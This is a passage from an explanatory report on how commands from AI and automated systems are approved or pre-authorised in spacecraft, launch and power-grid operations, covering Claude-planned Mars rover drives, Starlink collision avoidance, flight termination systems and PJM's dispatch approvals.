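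The collapse happened because players with AI could make large moves. Occasionally one made a large, bad change in output or consumption, and the next players often could not change theirs enough to compensate. When the researchers limited AI users to small moves, like the other players, the simulations settled at about −970,000, which is much better than the collapse but worse than the best results with a few unrestricted AI users. Giving players faster decisions, more reliable communications or a better chance of choosing the best action did not cause the same decline.

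This is a problem for approving each command separately. Suppose a power company's agent proposes a large cut in one plant's output. The company's operator can check that the cut is safe for the plant and saves money. But the cut could harm the grid if other companies can't make up the difference, and the operator may not be able to see whether they can. A grid coordinator such as PJM is better placed to review large changes, while changes below a set size could run without review.

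A successful trial with a few agents would also be weak evidence that a grid could handle many. An operating organisation might relax approval because its own agent had a good record, while its neighbours were doing the same.

Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight or keeping AI to non-critical roles. Their simulations support limits more directly than oversight, because they tested limits but included no human overseer. The model also leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures. The researchers could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they adapted, and their version could reach the same poor outcome even before they distinguished AI users from anyone else. The results are therefore a warning about many players making large independent moves, whether or not AI chooses those moves.

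### What the simulators leave out

Simulators contain only the faults their builders put in. The German test used an existing setting for solar panel health, and the opponent in the grid competition disconnected one line at a time, chosen from a fixed list of ten. A real satellite could have a damaged panel and a faulty battery sensor at once, with no written procedure for the combination.

Telemetry is also cleaner in most tests than in real operations. Agents in the grid competition could see the complete state of the grid at every step. Mylonas and colleagues did include missing data, invalid values and implausible readings, but software can flag these more easily than a voltage that is wrong but plausible.

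Timing can also differ between tests and real operation. *ASTREA* (Mousist, 2025) tested a language model that supervised a satellite's temperature controller. The model improved temperature stability on the ground, but aboard the International Space Station it at first responded too slowly for the rapid heating and cooling of low Earth orbit. Matching its schedule to the length of an orbit solved the problem. In grid control, the Greek digital twin calculates only steady conditions, so it cannot show what happens in the seconds after a breaker opens.

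The largest omission from these tests is a realistic operator. The Greek tests used a script in place of an operator, the grid competition used a budget, and the German demonstration used a cooperative person who dealt with one fault. None of them tested someone approving commands at the end of a night shift, after hundreds of good proposals and several false alarms. The Greek benchmark would record that no restricted action had run without approval even if a tired operator approved every proposal without reading it. Control room pilots can expose agents to real staff and live data, but harmful proposals may be too rare in a pilot to measure how many those staff catch.

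## How automated commands are approved in space and launch operations

Space missions already let software command equipment. In some, engineers check the whole plan before sending it to the spacecraft. In others, people write the rules months ahead, and no one makes a decision when the command runs.

### AI-planned drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove along routes that a generative AI model had planned. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover for NASA, used Anthropic's Claude. This was a first on another world, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Neither JPL nor Anthropic specifies the version of Claude.

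Human drivers normally study the terrain and sketch a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover takes up new instructions. For the December drives, Claude did this work using images taken from Mars orbit and data on the slope of the ground. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then drew a continuous path around the hazards.

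Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude planned a route for a Mars rover. JPL's engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then built a path from ten-metre segments, critiqued it and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers had developed for an earlier Mars mission.

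The engineers then ran the commands through JPL's digital twin of the rover, a simulation covering more than 500,000 variables. It tested whether the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software, projected the rover's position along the route and predicted hazards. JPL's drivers use the same simulation for their own plans every day.

The drivers also reviewed the route and changed it slightly. They more finely divided a part that passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. The review was useful because the drivers had photographs from the ground, which Claude had not seen and which showed the ripples more clearly than the view from orbit.

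The rover covered 210 metres on the first drive and 246 metres on the second, which took two and a half hours. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the rover comparing several possible paths from moment to moment as it moved between waypoints. It did not follow the planned line exactly. Claude chose the waypoints, the drivers approved them, and older software on the rover steered.

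Two successful drives are far too few to estimate how often the model would plan a dangerous route. The reviewers were also experts working on a first demonstration, so they were probably paying close attention. JPL's engineers estimate that Claude will halve the time it takes to plan a route, but drivers who had to check such plans every day might save less time or review them less carefully.

Staff losses give JPL a practical reason to want the saving. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a paper on operations from September 2024 to December 2025, reports that 25 people left the team that plans and analyses the rover's movements, reducing it by 53.2%. Because of budget cuts, JPL replaced only 40% of them. A smaller team benefits more from an AI planner but has fewer people to review the planner's work.

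### Limits for a rover's own decisions

Perseverance made many decisions on its own before Claude planned any of its routes. In the rover's standard autonomous mode, human planners draw "keep-out zones" in advance and approve them along with the destination. The rover then maps the ground from pairs of images and picks a path that avoids obstacles and those zones.

Maimone and colleagues break down the distance driven up to 11 December 2025:

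| Driving mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard autonomous | Steers around obstacles and keep-out zones | 31.9 km | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Checks the terrain and stops at an obstacle | 0.3 km | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | Follows the path sent from Earth | 9.9 km | 23.4% |

They also write that the rover did over 90% of its driving autonomously, which is hard to reconcile with this breakdown. The lower figure is safer for driving in which the rover could choose its own path. On its longest day, in June 2025, it drove 411.7 metres, all but about nine in the standard autonomous mode.

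Perseverance also had a limit that was too tight. When the rover landed, its software would not drive autonomously on ground that tilted by more than 16 degrees. Engineers had based that limit on a test rover's poor performance in pure sand. It caused little trouble on the crater floor, but from 20 March to 24 May 2024 the rover could not drive autonomously at all, because the ground was too steep, too rocky or both.

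A team then revised the limits and ran many simulated drives to check that the changes would not make the rover perform worse. The new software began running on Mars in August 2025. JPL had removed motors from its full-size test rover for another purpose, so some new features were not yet fully tested. The project installed the update with those features switched off until the tests were complete.

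Planners sometimes loosen a protection for a single drive. In late 2024, Perseverance crossed a 75-metre stretch so featureless that its software could not measure movement by comparing images. Two drives stopped early. For the third, the planners disabled the usual response to failed measurements and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose 20 metres because the ground was firm and the rover can free itself even after its wheels have spun in place for that distance. The measurements failed for the first 26 metres and then recovered.

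These changes were much better justified than the broad permissions that many users of coding agents grant to avoid interruptions. The planners knew what the limit protected against and how far they could relax it, and they had a physical reason to expect the rover to survive if they were wrong.

Perseverance also chooses some of its own scientific targets. Software called AEGIS finds rocks in a photograph, ranks them by features that scientists have selected, and points a laser at the best candidate to analyse its composition. Brown (2026), in *AI actually flying on spacecraft today is a narrow fix*, gives the accuracy of a Mars rover's target selection as 93%. This matches how often AEGIS picked the type of rock scientists wanted in early results from Curiosity, an older rover that uses the same software. Aiming without AEGIS did so about a quarter of the time.

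A 7% error rate is tolerable for choosing laser targets, though it would be unacceptable for commands that could strand the rover. A poor target wastes one measurement, and scientists can pick another rock the next day. Asking them to approve each target would lose more measurements, because the rover would often have driven on before their answer arrived.

### The Remote Agent experiment

In May 1999, NASA gave software called Remote Agent much wider authority over Deep Space 1, a probe built to test new technology. Remote Agent received goals instead of a list of commands. A planning program scheduled activities to meet the goals, and an executive program issued the commands. A third program compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to diagnose faults and suggest repairs. This level of autonomy corresponds to E4, the highest in the European operability standard.

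The experiment began on 17 May. The next morning, telemetry showed that Remote Agent had failed to switch off the probe's ion engine when planned, and controllers stopped the experiment. A timing error had left two parallel parts of the executive program each waiting for the other. The error was so rare that it had never appeared in ground tests. Before the flight, researchers had found an error of the same kind in a different part of the program.

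The controllers judged that the fault was unlikely to recur and did not send a repair. On 21 May they ran a shorter test of about six hours, in which Remote Agent handled simulated faults and completed the experiment's remaining objectives.

Approval before execution would not have prevented the first failure, because Remote Agent failed to issue a necessary command, which left no bad command for anyone to reject. The controllers noticed because they knew when the engine was supposed to stop. An organisation that relies on an approval screen therefore needs a separate alarm for expected commands that do not arrive, particularly when an agent is supposed to end something it has started.

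Parallel programs can run correctly thousands of times and then fail when two events happen in an unusual order, so passing many tests is weak evidence that a program has no such faults. Researchers found the earlier error by systematically analysing the possible orders of events.

### Software that approves another program's commands

More recent missions have moved the approval step on board. Shield AI (2026), a US defence company, reported in August that its Hivemind software had helped run a satellite in low Earth orbit. The satellite led a group of five simulated satellites. Hivemind balanced requests for images against battery charge, the condition of the spacecraft and the direction it had to point. Over 24 hours, the satellite carried out 189 commands that Hivemind had generated and another company's program, SAFE, had approved.

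That is close to the 200 commands a day in the earlier examples, but 189 is only the number of approved commands that ran. To judge how well the check works, an operating organisation would need to know how many harmful commands Hivemind generated and how many SAFE stopped. SAFE also worked with Hivemind on the planning, so the two could share mistaken assumptions about the battery or the satellite's position.

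AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, has let a neural network control a satellite in orbit, with two protective systems on board. A "watchdog" detects when the network is approaching a situation that engineers have not verified, so that control can pass to a backup. "Guardrails" monitor the satellite's state and the network's outputs, and intervene near preset safety boundaries.

On AFRL's flight, a neural network controlled the satellite while both protection systems ran in shadow mode, recording how they would have responded. Engineers usually leave a proven controller in charge and run the new one in shadow mode. AFRL's approach shows how the protections react to a real neural network in orbit, including whether they would interrupt it needlessly, but in shadow mode they could not have rescued the satellite.

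Running a calculation more than once is a simpler form of on-board checking. Perseverance can now work out its own position by matching photographs to a map made from orbit. It does this on a fast commercial processor that was not designed to withstand radiation and whose memory has at least 46 faulty bits. JPL blocked off the affected memory, and the rover accepts a position only when two runs agree, normally to within 10 centimetres.

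In February 2026, the first attempt failed a memory check, and the next two gave identical, valid answers, which the rover then used. Repeating the calculation protects well against random memory errors, but it would not detect an error in the map, because every run would repeat that error.

### Starlink's automatic collision avoidance

SpaceX uses pre-authorised limits on a much larger scale. Its Starlink constellation has more than 10,000 satellites, and each can plan and carry out an avoidance manoeuvre without a person approving it. People chose the threshold that triggers a manoeuvre.

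SpaceX (2026) gives that threshold as a collision probability of 3 in 10 million in its latest report to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio in the United States. The usual industry threshold, which ESA also applied to its Aeolus satellite, is 1 in 10,000, or about 330 times higher. SpaceX also uses criteria based on how closely two objects are expected to pass.

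From December 2025 to May 2026, the older generation of Starlink satellites made 65,137 avoidance manoeuvres and the newer generation made 142,015. That is 207,152 in total, or about 1,140 a day, one every 76 seconds. An operator who spent one minute on each would need 19 hours to review a single day's manoeuvres, and most reviews would take far longer. ESA's staff spent several days on the Aeolus manoeuvre.

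The workload comes partly from SpaceX's caution. A higher threshold for manoeuvring would mean fewer manoeuvres, perhaps few enough for people to review, but would leave many small risks unaddressed. Automation lets SpaceX respond to these risks with little staff time.

Most of the manoeuvres probably don't prevent a collision. If all 207,152 manoeuvres had responded to risks exactly at the threshold, the expected number of collisions from ignoring them all would have been 0.06. The real figure would be higher, since some risks were well above the threshold. Tommaso Sgobba, who heads an international space safety association, says some manoeuvres are also unnecessary because air drag is so hard to predict that collision probabilities are very inaccurate. He told Pultarova (2026), for *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, that satellites are "frequently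 dodging ghosts", which uses fuel and shortens their lives.

An operator working from the same uncertain prediction could not tell a real threat from a false one either.

#### How small risks add up

Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, praises SpaceX's handling of the traffic but expects a collision anyway. He told Pultarova that a manoeuvre leaves a residual collision probability of about one in a million, and that Starlink will have made a million manoeuvres as early as June 2027. If the risks are independent, then:

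probability of at least one collision = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is the residual risk after each manoeuvre and n is the number of manoeuvres. If p is one in a million and n is one million, the result is 63%.

The estimate depends heavily on p. Lewis's round figure of one in a million looks pessimistic for a manoeuvre that works as planned, because it is higher than the 3 in 10 million risk that triggers a manoeuvre. If p is 3 in 10 million, the probability falls to 26%, which is still substantial. Lewis says the constellation may be making more than a million manoeuvres a year by 2030. SpaceX made about 355,000 in the year to May 2026, already more than three times its total for 2024.

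Each manoeuvre can be within its limit while the total risk keeps growing. Control of that total lies with the people who decide how many satellites to launch and into which orbits. Sgobba wants regulators to require companies to predict, before they receive a licence, how many avoidance manoeuvres their satellites will make. Lewis says operators should keep their constellations in separate orbits.

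#### Who moves when both satellites can

Automatic avoidance creates a further problem if the other satellite can also manoeuvre, because two manoeuvres that are each sensible alone could move the satellites into each other's new path.

In 2021, NASA and SpaceX agreed on which of them would move when their spacecraft come close to each other. NASA described the agreement as a way to formalise their information sharing and responsibilities. SpaceNews reported that SpaceX agreed to move any Starlink satellite that comes close to the International Space Station or other NASA spacecraft in low orbit. Under the agreement, NASA will not manoeuvre during a potential close approach and will keep to its planned trajectory unless SpaceX informs it otherwise.

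NASA's controllers therefore no longer decide in each case whether to move their spacecraft out of a Starlink satellite's way. If they sometimes moved it, the satellite could not rely on its prediction of where the spacecraft would be. The NASA spacecraft's safety now depends on the Starlink satellite working, and on SpaceX telling NASA promptly if the satellite cannot move.

SpaceX and some other operators divide responsibility for avoiding collisions by time, so they do not need to negotiate each case. When another company's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, that company can move it well in advance, and SpaceX takes over closer to the encounter. If the first manoeuvre fails or only partly removes the risk, the Starlink satellite can still move. Outside such agreements, other operators moved their satellites to avoid Starlink satellites fewer than 20 times in six months.

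All of these arrangements need accurate predictions of where satellites will be. SpaceX complains that some operators do not share their predictions, share them too late, or publish physically impossible ones. Starlink describes a case from late 2025 in which another operator was manoeuvring its satellite without sharing its plans. Five hours before that satellite was due to pass a Starlink satellite, the expected distance between them fell from about 9,000 metres to about 60 metres. SpaceX's tracking system, Stargaze, detected the change, and within an hour the Starlink satellite had planned a manoeuvre.

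Five hours is enough for a person to approve one manoeuvre, if someone is on duty and the satellite passes a ground station in time. SpaceX's case for automation depends more on the number of manoeuvres it has to handle, about 1,140 a day, any of which might become this urgent.

### Destroying a rocket in flight

A rocket that veers off course can threaten a town within seconds. For most of the history of spaceflight, a safety officer on the ground watched the rocket's track and could send a radio command to destroy it. Artemis II still used this arrangement. In February 2017, a Falcon 9 launched from Florida with an autonomous flight termination system as its main protection. In this type of system, an on-board computer decides whether to destroy the rocket. The launch was the first operational use of such a system in Florida.

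The computer receives position and speed from satellite navigation and from motion sensors, through equipment that is separate from the rocket's own guidance system. A guidance fault could otherwise mislead the program that was supposed to respond to it. From this data, the computer keeps calculating where the debris would fall if the engines stopped at that moment. If air resistance and the curve of the Earth are left out, the calculation is:

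time to fall = (v + √(v² + 2gh)) / g

distance travelled while falling = u × time to fall

Here v is the upward speed, u is the horizontal speed, h is the height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A rocket 30 kilometres up, climbing at 800 metres a second and moving sideways at 1,000, would fall for about 195 seconds and land 195 kilometres further on.

The same calculation shows why a few seconds matter. If the engines add 30 metres a second of sideways speed every second, the predicted impact point moves nearly six kilometres a second. If a safety officer needed five seconds to recognise a problem and press a button, the point would move almost 30 kilometres in that time.

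Safety engineers write the rules for each flight beforehand. NASA's version of the software uses four basic kinds:

- **Thresholds:** a measurement, such as speed or direction, must stay within a set range.
- **Boundaries:** the rocket or its predicted impact point must not cross a line on the map.
- **Gates:** the rocket may continue towards a populated area only if it has passed through a specified opening, which shows that it is on course.
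- **Time without data:** if valid navigation data stops, the rocket may keep flying only for as long as it could not reach a protected area.

The last rule addresses the problem of faulty telemetry. A rocket without tracking data might be flying perfectly, but nobody can know, so the engineers decide in advance how long it can keep flying that way.

Redundancy protects against the opposite failure, in which a dangerous rocket keeps flying. The system has duplicate computers, sensors and batteries, so one broken part does not disable it. But if any one computer can destroy the rocket, each extra computer is another possible source of a false command, so engineers also need interlocks that make accidental commands unlikely.

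#### Why regulators accepted the system

Safety officers already followed written criteria for destroying a rocket, and engineers could turn most of these into rules for the new system's computer, so regulators did not have to trust a machine's judgement about an unfamiliar situation. Engineers could then run the program through many simulated flights, both normal and faulty, and check whether it gave the right answer each time.

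SpaceX also flew the system in shadow mode on earlier Falcon 9 launches. The computer recorded its decisions while the safety officer kept authority, so engineers could compare its decisions with the officer's. Most of those flights went normally, so they were good evidence that the system would not destroy a healthy rocket. They provided less evidence of how it would respond to a failing one, so the engineers relied on simulations for that.

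US flight-safety rules generally call for a reliability of 0.999 with 95% confidence when a failure could seriously endanger the public. By the rule of thumb used earlier, demonstrating this through flights alone would take about 3,000 consecutive flights without a failure. Manufacturers instead test the components under heat, vibration and shock, and analyse the design. This works because the program is small and fixed, but it would be much less convincing for an AI agent that might respond differently to the same readings.

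Automation also removed some weak points. The older system needs radar and radio stations along the rocket's path, and a radio link that still works when a flight goes wrong. It can also give the officer bad information. In May 2017, safety officials ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron, which was flying normally, because misconfigured ground equipment had lost the rocket's data.

An automatic decision still depends on the equipment that carries it out. When the first full-size Starship went out of control in April 2023, its automatic system fired the explosives, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. A human officer using the same explosives would have faced the same delay.

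People still make the important decisions before liftoff, but nobody needs to approve the command to destroy the rocket after liftoff. Engineers and safety officials have to agree on the boundaries and other rules beforehand, and check that the correct file is on the rocket. On launch day, they confirm that the system is working, that ships and aircraft have left the danger area, and that the weather is acceptable. The launch team can refuse to launch if any of these requirements is not met.

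### Countdown software that can stop a launch

Countdown software has a narrower power that is seldom controversial. It can stop a launch without human approval but needs that approval to begin one.

Some launch commands are too urgent to wait for an operator's approval. On 18 August 1994, the computers on the Space Shuttle Endeavour shut down all three main engines 1.9 seconds before the planned liftoff, after a temperature in one engine's oxygen pump exceeded its limit. A controller could not have read the temperature, understood it and reacted before liftoff.

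This lopsided authority suits a rocket on the pad because stopping usually leaves it in a safe state. The crew or payload stays on the ground, and engineers can look for the cause of the problem. Just after liftoff, the same rule would be dangerous because a rocket whose engines shut down would fall back onto the pad. The software therefore has to change its response as the rocket leaves the ground.

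A false alarm can also use up a launch window, and a hold called by people can contribute to a later shutdown by software. In February 2016, launch controllers held a Falcon 9 countdown because a boat had entered the danger area, and the rocket's supercooled oxygen warmed during the wait. When the countdown resumed and the engines lit, the software detected low thrust and shut them down. SpaceX's Elon Musk attributed the low-thrust alarm to the warmer oxygen and a helium bubble.

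An AI agent could first receive similar authority to pause a procedure that appeared to be going wrong, while an operator would have to approve its commands to start something. This works only where a pause is safe and someone is available to deal with it. An engine burn that a spacecraft needs to enter orbit meets neither condition, and stopping it halfway could lose the mission.

### AstroForge and the dispute over satellite autonomy

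AstroForge, a US start-up that hopes to mine asteroids, wants to remove ground control almost entirely. It plans to fly an autonomous system called Solo in shadow mode first, and then, in 2027, a spacecraft that receives no commands from Earth.

Autonomy appeals to the company partly because of its earlier attempt at deep space. Aerospace America reports that the company lost its first asteroid spacecraft, Odin, to a communications failure about 24 hours after launch in February 2025. An autonomous spacecraft might continue its mission after such a failure, but if it also could not transmit, the company would learn nothing from it.

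AstroForge has redesigned its next spacecraft, DeepSpace-2, to avoid a similar failure, and is paying about $10 million for it. According to isstracker.pl's *AstroForge completes DeepSpace-2 spacecraft*, the company finished assembling it in June 2026 and planned to send it past an asteroid, launching late that year alongside a lunar lander. AstroForge had not yet launched a successor to Odin then, and the flight without ground commands was still planned for the following year.

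Flying without commands is an operating choice that AstroForge can abandon if something goes wrong. Flying without a command receiver would be difficult to license, because the international Radio Regulations require a spacecraft to have equipment that lets operators on the ground switch off its transmitter when the rules require it. AstroForge could meet this requirement with a receiver that it does not intend to use. The receiver would also give its engineers a last resort, as the ability to stop Remote Agent did on Deep Space 1.

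The general case for more autonomy rests on the operators' workload. In *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, Halliwell (2026), a former chief technology officer of the satellite company SES, argues that constellations now produce more warnings than human teams can assess. Under his proposal, operators would still set the rules and could step in. SpaceX's record supports him on the workload, since no plausible team could study Starlink's 1,140 manoeuvres a day.

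The record is weaker support for the "AI" in his title. Starlink's satellites compare the calculated probability of a collision with a fixed threshold, a task that people defined precisely in advance. Their success at this does not show that a language model could be trusted to handle an unfamiliar fault.

Tremper (2026) raised similar doubts three weeks earlier in the Science News article *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*. The article compares real AI with the fictional kind that steers through unknown dangers and keeps a crew alive, and concludes that real AI is "not intelligent enough to do that yet". Brown similarly describes the AI now used on spacecraft as a set of narrow fixes, mostly for limits on how much data a spacecraft can exchange with Earth.

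Halliwell and Tremper are largely discussing different jobs. A system that is ready to move satellites away from debris may not be ready to protect astronauts from an unforeseen fault. The examples in orbit and on Mars fit this division fairly well. People let software act alone when they can state the acceptable outcomes beforehand, as with laser targets, or when it can apply a tested rule faster than they can. They still reviewed Claude's routes, where a plausible plan could have led the rover into sand.

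Better models alone will not settle the dispute. The most capable ones run in data centres, while the fast processor on the Perseverance rover has only 2 gigabytes of memory, some of it faulty. A distant spacecraft would have to carry a smaller model or wait for answers from a larger one on Earth, and waiting would bring back the signal delay that autonomy was meant to avoid.

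## How automated commands are approved in grid control rooms

In a grid control room, whether anyone approves a command depends largely on how fast it has to take effect. PJM's dispatchers approve a new set of power plant targets about every five minutes. The regulation signal that fine-tunes the plants' output changes every two seconds without approval.

| Type of control | Timing | What happens before the command takes effect |
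|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | A fraction of a second to a few seconds after a fault | Engineers have chosen the settings |
| PJM's regulation signal | Every two seconds | A program has assigned regulation to plants about an hour ahead |
| PJM's five-minute dispatch | About ten minutes ahead | A dispatcher approves a solution |
| Starting extra gas turbines at PJM | Up to two hours ahead | A program recommends which turbines to start |

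PJM has reason to be more careful about starting a turbine than about adjusting one that is already running, because a started turbine has to run for two hours by default. But the program that recommends which turbines to start also decides on its own when to call on certain customers who have offered to use less power at a given price.

### Relays and load shedding

A common type of protective relay, the overcurrent relay, trips a breaker when too much current flows through a line. Engineers choose a threshold current and a multiplier that makes the relay faster or slower. On one widely used curve, the time before the relay trips, in seconds, is:

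t = M × 0.14 / ((I / I_s)^0.02 − 1)

Here I is the measured current, I_s is the threshold and M is the multiplier. If M is 0.1, a current of twice the threshold trips the breaker after about one second, and a current of ten times the threshold after about 0.3 seconds. Engineers set longer delays on relays further from a likely fault, so that they act only if the nearest relay fails. Waiting for an operator's approval would leave the fault in place for longer and add a varying delay that could upset this order.

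Grid frequency falls when generation suddenly drops below demand. To stop the fall, automatic underfrequency load shedding schemes disconnect customers at preset frequencies. NERC's *Single Phase Fault Precipitates Loss of Generation and Load* (2020) describes a British case that began with a lightning strike and led to the loss of 1,878 megawatts of generation. When the frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, against a normal 50, the schemes disconnected 931 megawatts of demand. The frequency then stabilised, and operators dispatched other resources to help it recover.

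Disconnecting that many customers is a high-impact action, and under the 2026 government guidance, a person should approve it in advance if an AI agent proposes it. But in load shedding, people approve only the thresholds and the amount of demand to cut, because the frequency could fall much further while an operator decided.

### Automatic generation control

Automatic generation control (AGC) produces the regulation signal that PJM sends every two seconds. It responds partly to grid frequency, which PJM shares with the rest of the Eastern Interconnection, the network that covers most of eastern North America. PJM serves about a third of that network's demand, so even a small change in frequency has a large effect on PJM's area control error, the measure of imbalance that AGC is meant to correct.

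In 2020, PJM's frequency setting was 1,382.2 megawatts per 0.1 hertz. If a power plant failed in another region and the frequency fell by 0.02 hertz, the frequency term alone would lower PJM's area control error by about 276 megawatts. PJM's plants would then need to produce more, although nothing had gone wrong in its own area.

Nobody reviews individual AGC signals, so a software error can reach many plants at once. Hatch (2023), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, describes a translation error that followed an organisation's quarterly update of its grid model. The error caused AGC to send invalid output instructions to the organisation's power plants, and the area control error moved outside its expected range.

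In this case, it was best for people to review the model updates, which happened four times a year, rather than the signals. Engineers could run an updated model in shadow mode and compare its instructions with the old model's before switching over.

A correct command can also produce the wrong response. Dajewski (2024), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, reports a case in which grid frequency stayed at 59.93 hertz, below the normal 60. The grid operator raised the AGC targets of all participating plants and batteries, but several batteries responded incorrectly because of a wrong setting in their own frequency controls. Checking the new targets beforehand would not have revealed that setting.

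### How PJM prepares a dispatch solution

PJM's five-minute dispatch program has to account for how quickly each plant can change its output. Shah (2024), in *Education*, explains how it does this by dividing a ten-minute look-ahead into two halves. The first half estimates where a plant will be in five minutes:

starting point = min(max(previous target, current output − 5r), current output + 5r)

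Here r is how many megawatts the plant's output can change each minute. Suppose a plant is producing 60 megawatts, its previous target was 70 and r is 2. It can reach anything from 50 to 70 megawatts in five minutes, so the program assumes it will reach 70. In the next five minutes it can rise by another 10, so its new target can be as high as 80.

The program runs five versions, or "cases", every five minutes. They take about a minute and a half to solve, and the dispatcher then has about two minutes to review them. A dispatcher who used the full two minutes each time would spend 40% of a shift reviewing cases. PJM's earlier presentation, *Five Minute Dispatch and Pricing* (2019), lists about 2.5 seconds "to approve" a case, but that may be the software's processing time rather than the time a dispatcher takes to decide.

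Dispatchers influence the solutions before seeing them, mainly through "load bias", a correction in megawatts to the demand forecast. *Five Minute Dispatch and Pricing* (Josyula, 2019), a presentation from PJM's independent market monitor, reports that 73% of the cases PJM ran in the first five months of 2019 had a downward correction and 12% had none. The average correction was −551 megawatts.

To enter a correction, dispatchers must first form a view of demand, which gives them the kind of expectation that the pilots in Olson and Sarter's study often lacked.

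PJM's *SCED Case Input Bias* (2020) describes how dispatchers then chose among the results of SCED, the dispatch program. Each run produced three versions, one with the basic correction, one with a lower demand figure and one with a higher figure. The dispatcher approved a version by pressing a button marked "0", "−" or "+". PJM told dispatchers to choose the version that would keep the area control error within its limits, while also considering overloaded transmission lines.

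In May 2020, dispatchers approved 9,416 cases. About 51% were the basic version and 49% were one of the other two, so dispatchers were not simply accepting the default. The coding agent users, by contrast, approved almost every permission request, although choosing between three reasonable plans is a different task from spotting a dangerous one.

Choosing among versions protects against a wrong demand forecast much better than against other errors, because all the versions in a run share most of their data. In Shah's example, a solar farm with a stated maximum output of 100 megawatts is producing 50, and a nearby line is overloaded. The program raises the farm's target to 100 megawatts, which would relieve the line, and its next solution shows no overload. But if the farm can't produce more than 50 megawatts, perhaps because of cloud, the line stays overloaded.

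PJM's energy management system measures the actual flow on the line and continues to show the overload, so the dispatcher can order another plant to change its output. A dispatcher who looked only at the program's solution would miss the overload.

### How many solutions dispatchers approve

The market monitor's counts for January to May 2019 show how often dispatchers approved solutions and how they treated the unusual ones that indicated a reserve shortage. A reserve shortage means that too little spare capacity is ready to replace a failed plant.

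| January to May 2019 | Solved | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 242,076 | 62,252 | 25.7% |
| Solutions showing a reserve shortage | 2,341 | 28 | 1.2% |

Each run produced three versions of a solution and a dispatcher needed only one, so the other 74.3% of solutions were not all rejected as unsafe. If dispatchers never approved two versions from the same run, they approved one in about 77% of runs. Many of the remaining runs were probably unneeded, since the program ran every three minutes to produce targets for five-minute intervals. Josyula's figures do not include the dispatchers' reasons, so we cannot tell from them how many harmful solutions the approval step stopped.

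Dispatchers approved about 412 solutions a day, or one every three and a half minutes. PJM later reduced this workload by running the program less often. The interval between automatic runs rose from three minutes to four in February 2020 and to five that June, apart from a short trial in May. Dispatchers approved 12,890 solutions in May 2019 and 9,416 in May 2020, a fall of 27%.

The change also matched prices more closely to dispatch. PJM calculates electricity prices every five minutes from an approved solution. When dispatchers approved solutions more often than that, some were never used to set prices, and plants could receive instructions that did not match the price they were paid. PJM (2020) told federal regulators that the share of approved solutions used for pricing rose from an average of 76% in the first half of the year to 90% after the June change.

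#### Shortage solutions

Dispatchers were about 22 times less likely to approve a solution that showed a reserve shortage than one that did not. This may have been reasonable, because a shortage is more likely to appear in the solution with the highest demand, and a dispatcher who thought that figure too high would choose another solution.

But a shortage solution can also trigger much higher prices, known as shortage pricing, so a dispatcher's choice can affect what many customers pay. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), the market monitor's annual report, gives newer figures, although they count five-minute intervals rather than solutions:

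| Five-minute intervals in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| At least one solution showed a reserve shortage | 5,496 |
| More than one solution showed a reserve shortage | 1,824 |
| PJM triggered shortage pricing | 147 |

In two thirds of the 5,496 intervals, only one solution showed a shortage. The dispatcher had other solutions to choose from, which fits the innocent explanation. That explanation is less convincing for the other 1,824 intervals, in which several solutions showed a shortage, because at most 8% of those intervals led to shortage pricing. Even in those intervals, some of the solutions may have relied on a demand forecast that the dispatcher knew was too high.

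PJM now reports these approvals to its members every month. Its *System Operations Report* (2026) for February lists 34 approved shortage cases, with the time of each and contributing factors such as demand, and the June report lists eight. Publishing the approvals helps outsiders question them, but a record of the shortage solutions that dispatchers did not approve would be more useful for judging how they use their discretion.

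### The argument over dispatchers' discretion

Since 2018, the market monitor has asked PJM to minimise discretion by defining clear criteria for approving dispatch solutions. The monitor says PJM has only partly done this. The rules now specify which program's solutions count when PJM approves a shortage case, but not how a dispatcher should choose between solutions or how much to correct the demand forecast.

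Monitoring Analytics also objects to changes to transmission line limits. PJM can set a line's limit in the dispatch program below its actual limit. For example, if PJM lowers a 1,000-megawatt limit to 949 megawatts, a solution that sends 970 megawatts through the line exceeds the lowered limit, although the line could carry 30 megawatts more. The program then applies a penalty that raises prices.

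In 2025, PJM used a lowered limit in 83% of the cases where a solution exceeded a line's limit. The average reduction was 5.1%. The monitor estimates that penalties for exceeding line limits, including limits that had not been lowered, added $4.58 billion to the cost of electricity that year. Using the full limits would have removed 99.4% of the penalties' effect on the average price, if everything else had stayed the same.

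The estimate does not include the value of preventing any real overloads, and a safety margin can be worth paying for. It does show that approving commands is only one part of a dispatcher's influence, and possibly not the most important. The same would be true with an AI agent, so an organisation that recorded every approval but not who had changed the agent's inputs and limits could miss the most important decision.

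PJM defends its dispatchers' discretion on reliability grounds. In a statement attached to its 2020 filing, Rebecca Carroll, then its director of dispatch, said dispatchers consider how well plants are following instructions, how closely demand is tracking the forecast, and whether power lines are within their limits, all of which can change quickly. After losing its largest plant, for example, PJM has to recover within 15 minutes, and dispatchers may need to run and approve a new solution at once instead of waiting for the next one.

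This is a good reason to let dispatchers act outside the five-minute schedule, but PJM could still set a written default rule for choosing a solution and require dispatchers to record their reasons when they depart from it.

### What automatic approval would change

In the same filing, PJM described a possible long-term reform in which the software would automatically approve a solution if a dispatcher did not approve one within five minutes. PJM was not yet asking regulators to allow this and said it needed more analysis first. Under its revised manual for December 2026, dispatchers still select the solution.

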